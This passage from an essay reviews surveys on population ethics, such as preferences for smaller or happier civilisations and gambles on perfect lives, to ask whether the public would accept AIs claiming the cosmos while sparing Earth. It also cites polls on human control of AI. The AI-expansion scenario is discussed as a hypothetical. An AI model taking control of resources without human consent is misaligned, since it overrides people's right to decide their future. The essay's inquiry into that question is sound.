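|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 |

At the largest sizes, participants slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. When they could name any size, the median answer was 1.5 million people, about 0.02% of the world's current population.

If people judge the whole future this way, Earth alone could hold as many people as they want. However, some participants worried about crowding even though the instructions ruled it out. The instructions also didn't say whether other humans existed elsewhere, so participants may have pictured one society among many. Finally, both civilisations in each pair lasted equally long, whereas humans confined to Earth would also lose most of the time they could otherwise have.

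Participants who compared unhappy civilisations preferred the smaller one, and their preference grew stronger as the numbers increased. People like them might care more about whether the AIs fill the galaxies with suffering than whether humans fill them with happiness. In a related experiment, about 140 Americans considered a world where some people were mildly happy and the rest were unhappy to the same degree. On average, they thought about 62% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. A similar number of other participants considered lives that contained both happy and unhappy time, and on average they thought about 60% of that time would have to be happy. Across both groups, more than a third thought 50% or 51% would be enough.

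People may demand much more before creating a world from nothing. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a study in which people on average required about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. By that standard, settling the galaxies would be worthwhile only if no more than about 1% of the inhabitants were unhappy. The Center, which campaigns against suffering, suggests that people might apply a similar standard to space settlement but would like studies to test this directly.

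People also cared about average happiness. Another 461 Americans compared civilisations whose members were all happy or all unhappy, with happiness rated from −100 to 100. They preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100. But they preferred the 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50, although the billion had 500,000 times as much happiness in total. They might similarly prefer a blissful Earth to a cosmos full of moderately happy people. If both were equally blissful, caring about the average would give them no reason to prefer either.

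### Gambling a good life for a perfect one

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi mention informal polls in which people generally refused a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If people were going by expected value, refusing would mean they consider the life ahead of them at least half as good as the one offered.

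MacAskill and Assadi give no sample size or exact wording, and they note that people may refuse just because they don't want to die. To avoid this problem, they propose another choice, between a gamble and a guaranteed ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of your life. The gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad overall. They think the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse, but this is their intuition and not a poll result.

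Even a careful survey on such gambles would not settle whether Earth is nearly as good as the cosmos. The gambles are about improving one person's life, but most of the value of a flourishing cosmos would come from the lives of additional people. Someone could refuse to risk death for a perfect life and still think that twice as many happy people would be twice as good.

### Who should be in control

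Polls about AI suggest people want humans to stay in charge. In a 2023 survey of Americans, the Sentience Institute found support for human control of AI and for government control of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns for such regulation.

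Beliefnet reported a survey in which 41% of young American voters supported letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49% strongly opposed it. About 35% would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

These answers don't show what people would think of AIs that controlled everything except Earth, because the polls don't separate people's reasons for wanting human control. Someone who fears that AIs will hurt people would have much less reason to object to AIs that reliably respected human rights, but someone who wants humanity to decide its own future might still object.

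In *Superintelligence survey*, an online survey that accompanied his book, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asked who should control a superintelligence, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of 12 futures people preferred. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, describes these futures, including a "libertarian utopia" in which property rights let humans and superintelligences live together peacefully, and one in which humans die out but regard the AIs as worthy descendants. The spared-Earth outcome combines the secure property of the first with the AI expansion that people might imagine in the second, so a preference for either would not show how people judge the combination. Nearly 15,000 people had answered when Tegmark published the results, but they had chosen to take part, so their views may not be typical.

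### Large numbers and second thoughts

Many people struggle with the arithmetic in these questions. Caviola and colleagues asked 825 Americans to compare two civilisations, such as 4,000 people with a happiness of 60 each and 6,000 people with a happiness of 40. Both totals are 240,000, but only 47% recognised that they were equal. People who find this difficult are unlikely to reliably grasp the difference between 10¹⁸ lives and 10³⁵. Still, those who did the sums correctly also preferred the civilisation with the higher average, so confusion doesn't fully explain the results.

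People also contradict themselves. In another experiment, many participants thought a world of 1,000 miserable people would be better with 1,000 more whose misery was slightly less severe but still nearly the worst possible, because adding them would improve the average. Yet when asked about the general principle, participants tended to say that adding such people was bad.

Asking participants to think carefully made them give more weight to total happiness, though they still preferred 1,000 extremely happy people to a billion moderately happy ones. Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. More reflection might therefore lead people to take losing the rest of the universe more seriously, but neither study asked about that loss.

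*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute post about the extinction experiments, suggests that people's views on extinction may be unstable partly because most have not thought much about it. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers behind the population experiments also cautions against simply accepting people's intuitive reactions or basing policy on them. Even a stable judgement shared by most people could be wrong. People focused on existential risk could also be wrong, and they may have chosen that work because they already thought extinction uniquely bad.

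People's wishes could matter even if their judgements about value were mistaken. If a government or company planned to let AIs take the rest of the universe, its right to do so would depend partly on whether the public agreed. A survey could help to show whether they did, if it described the choice clearly and included people outside the few countries that most of these studies cover.
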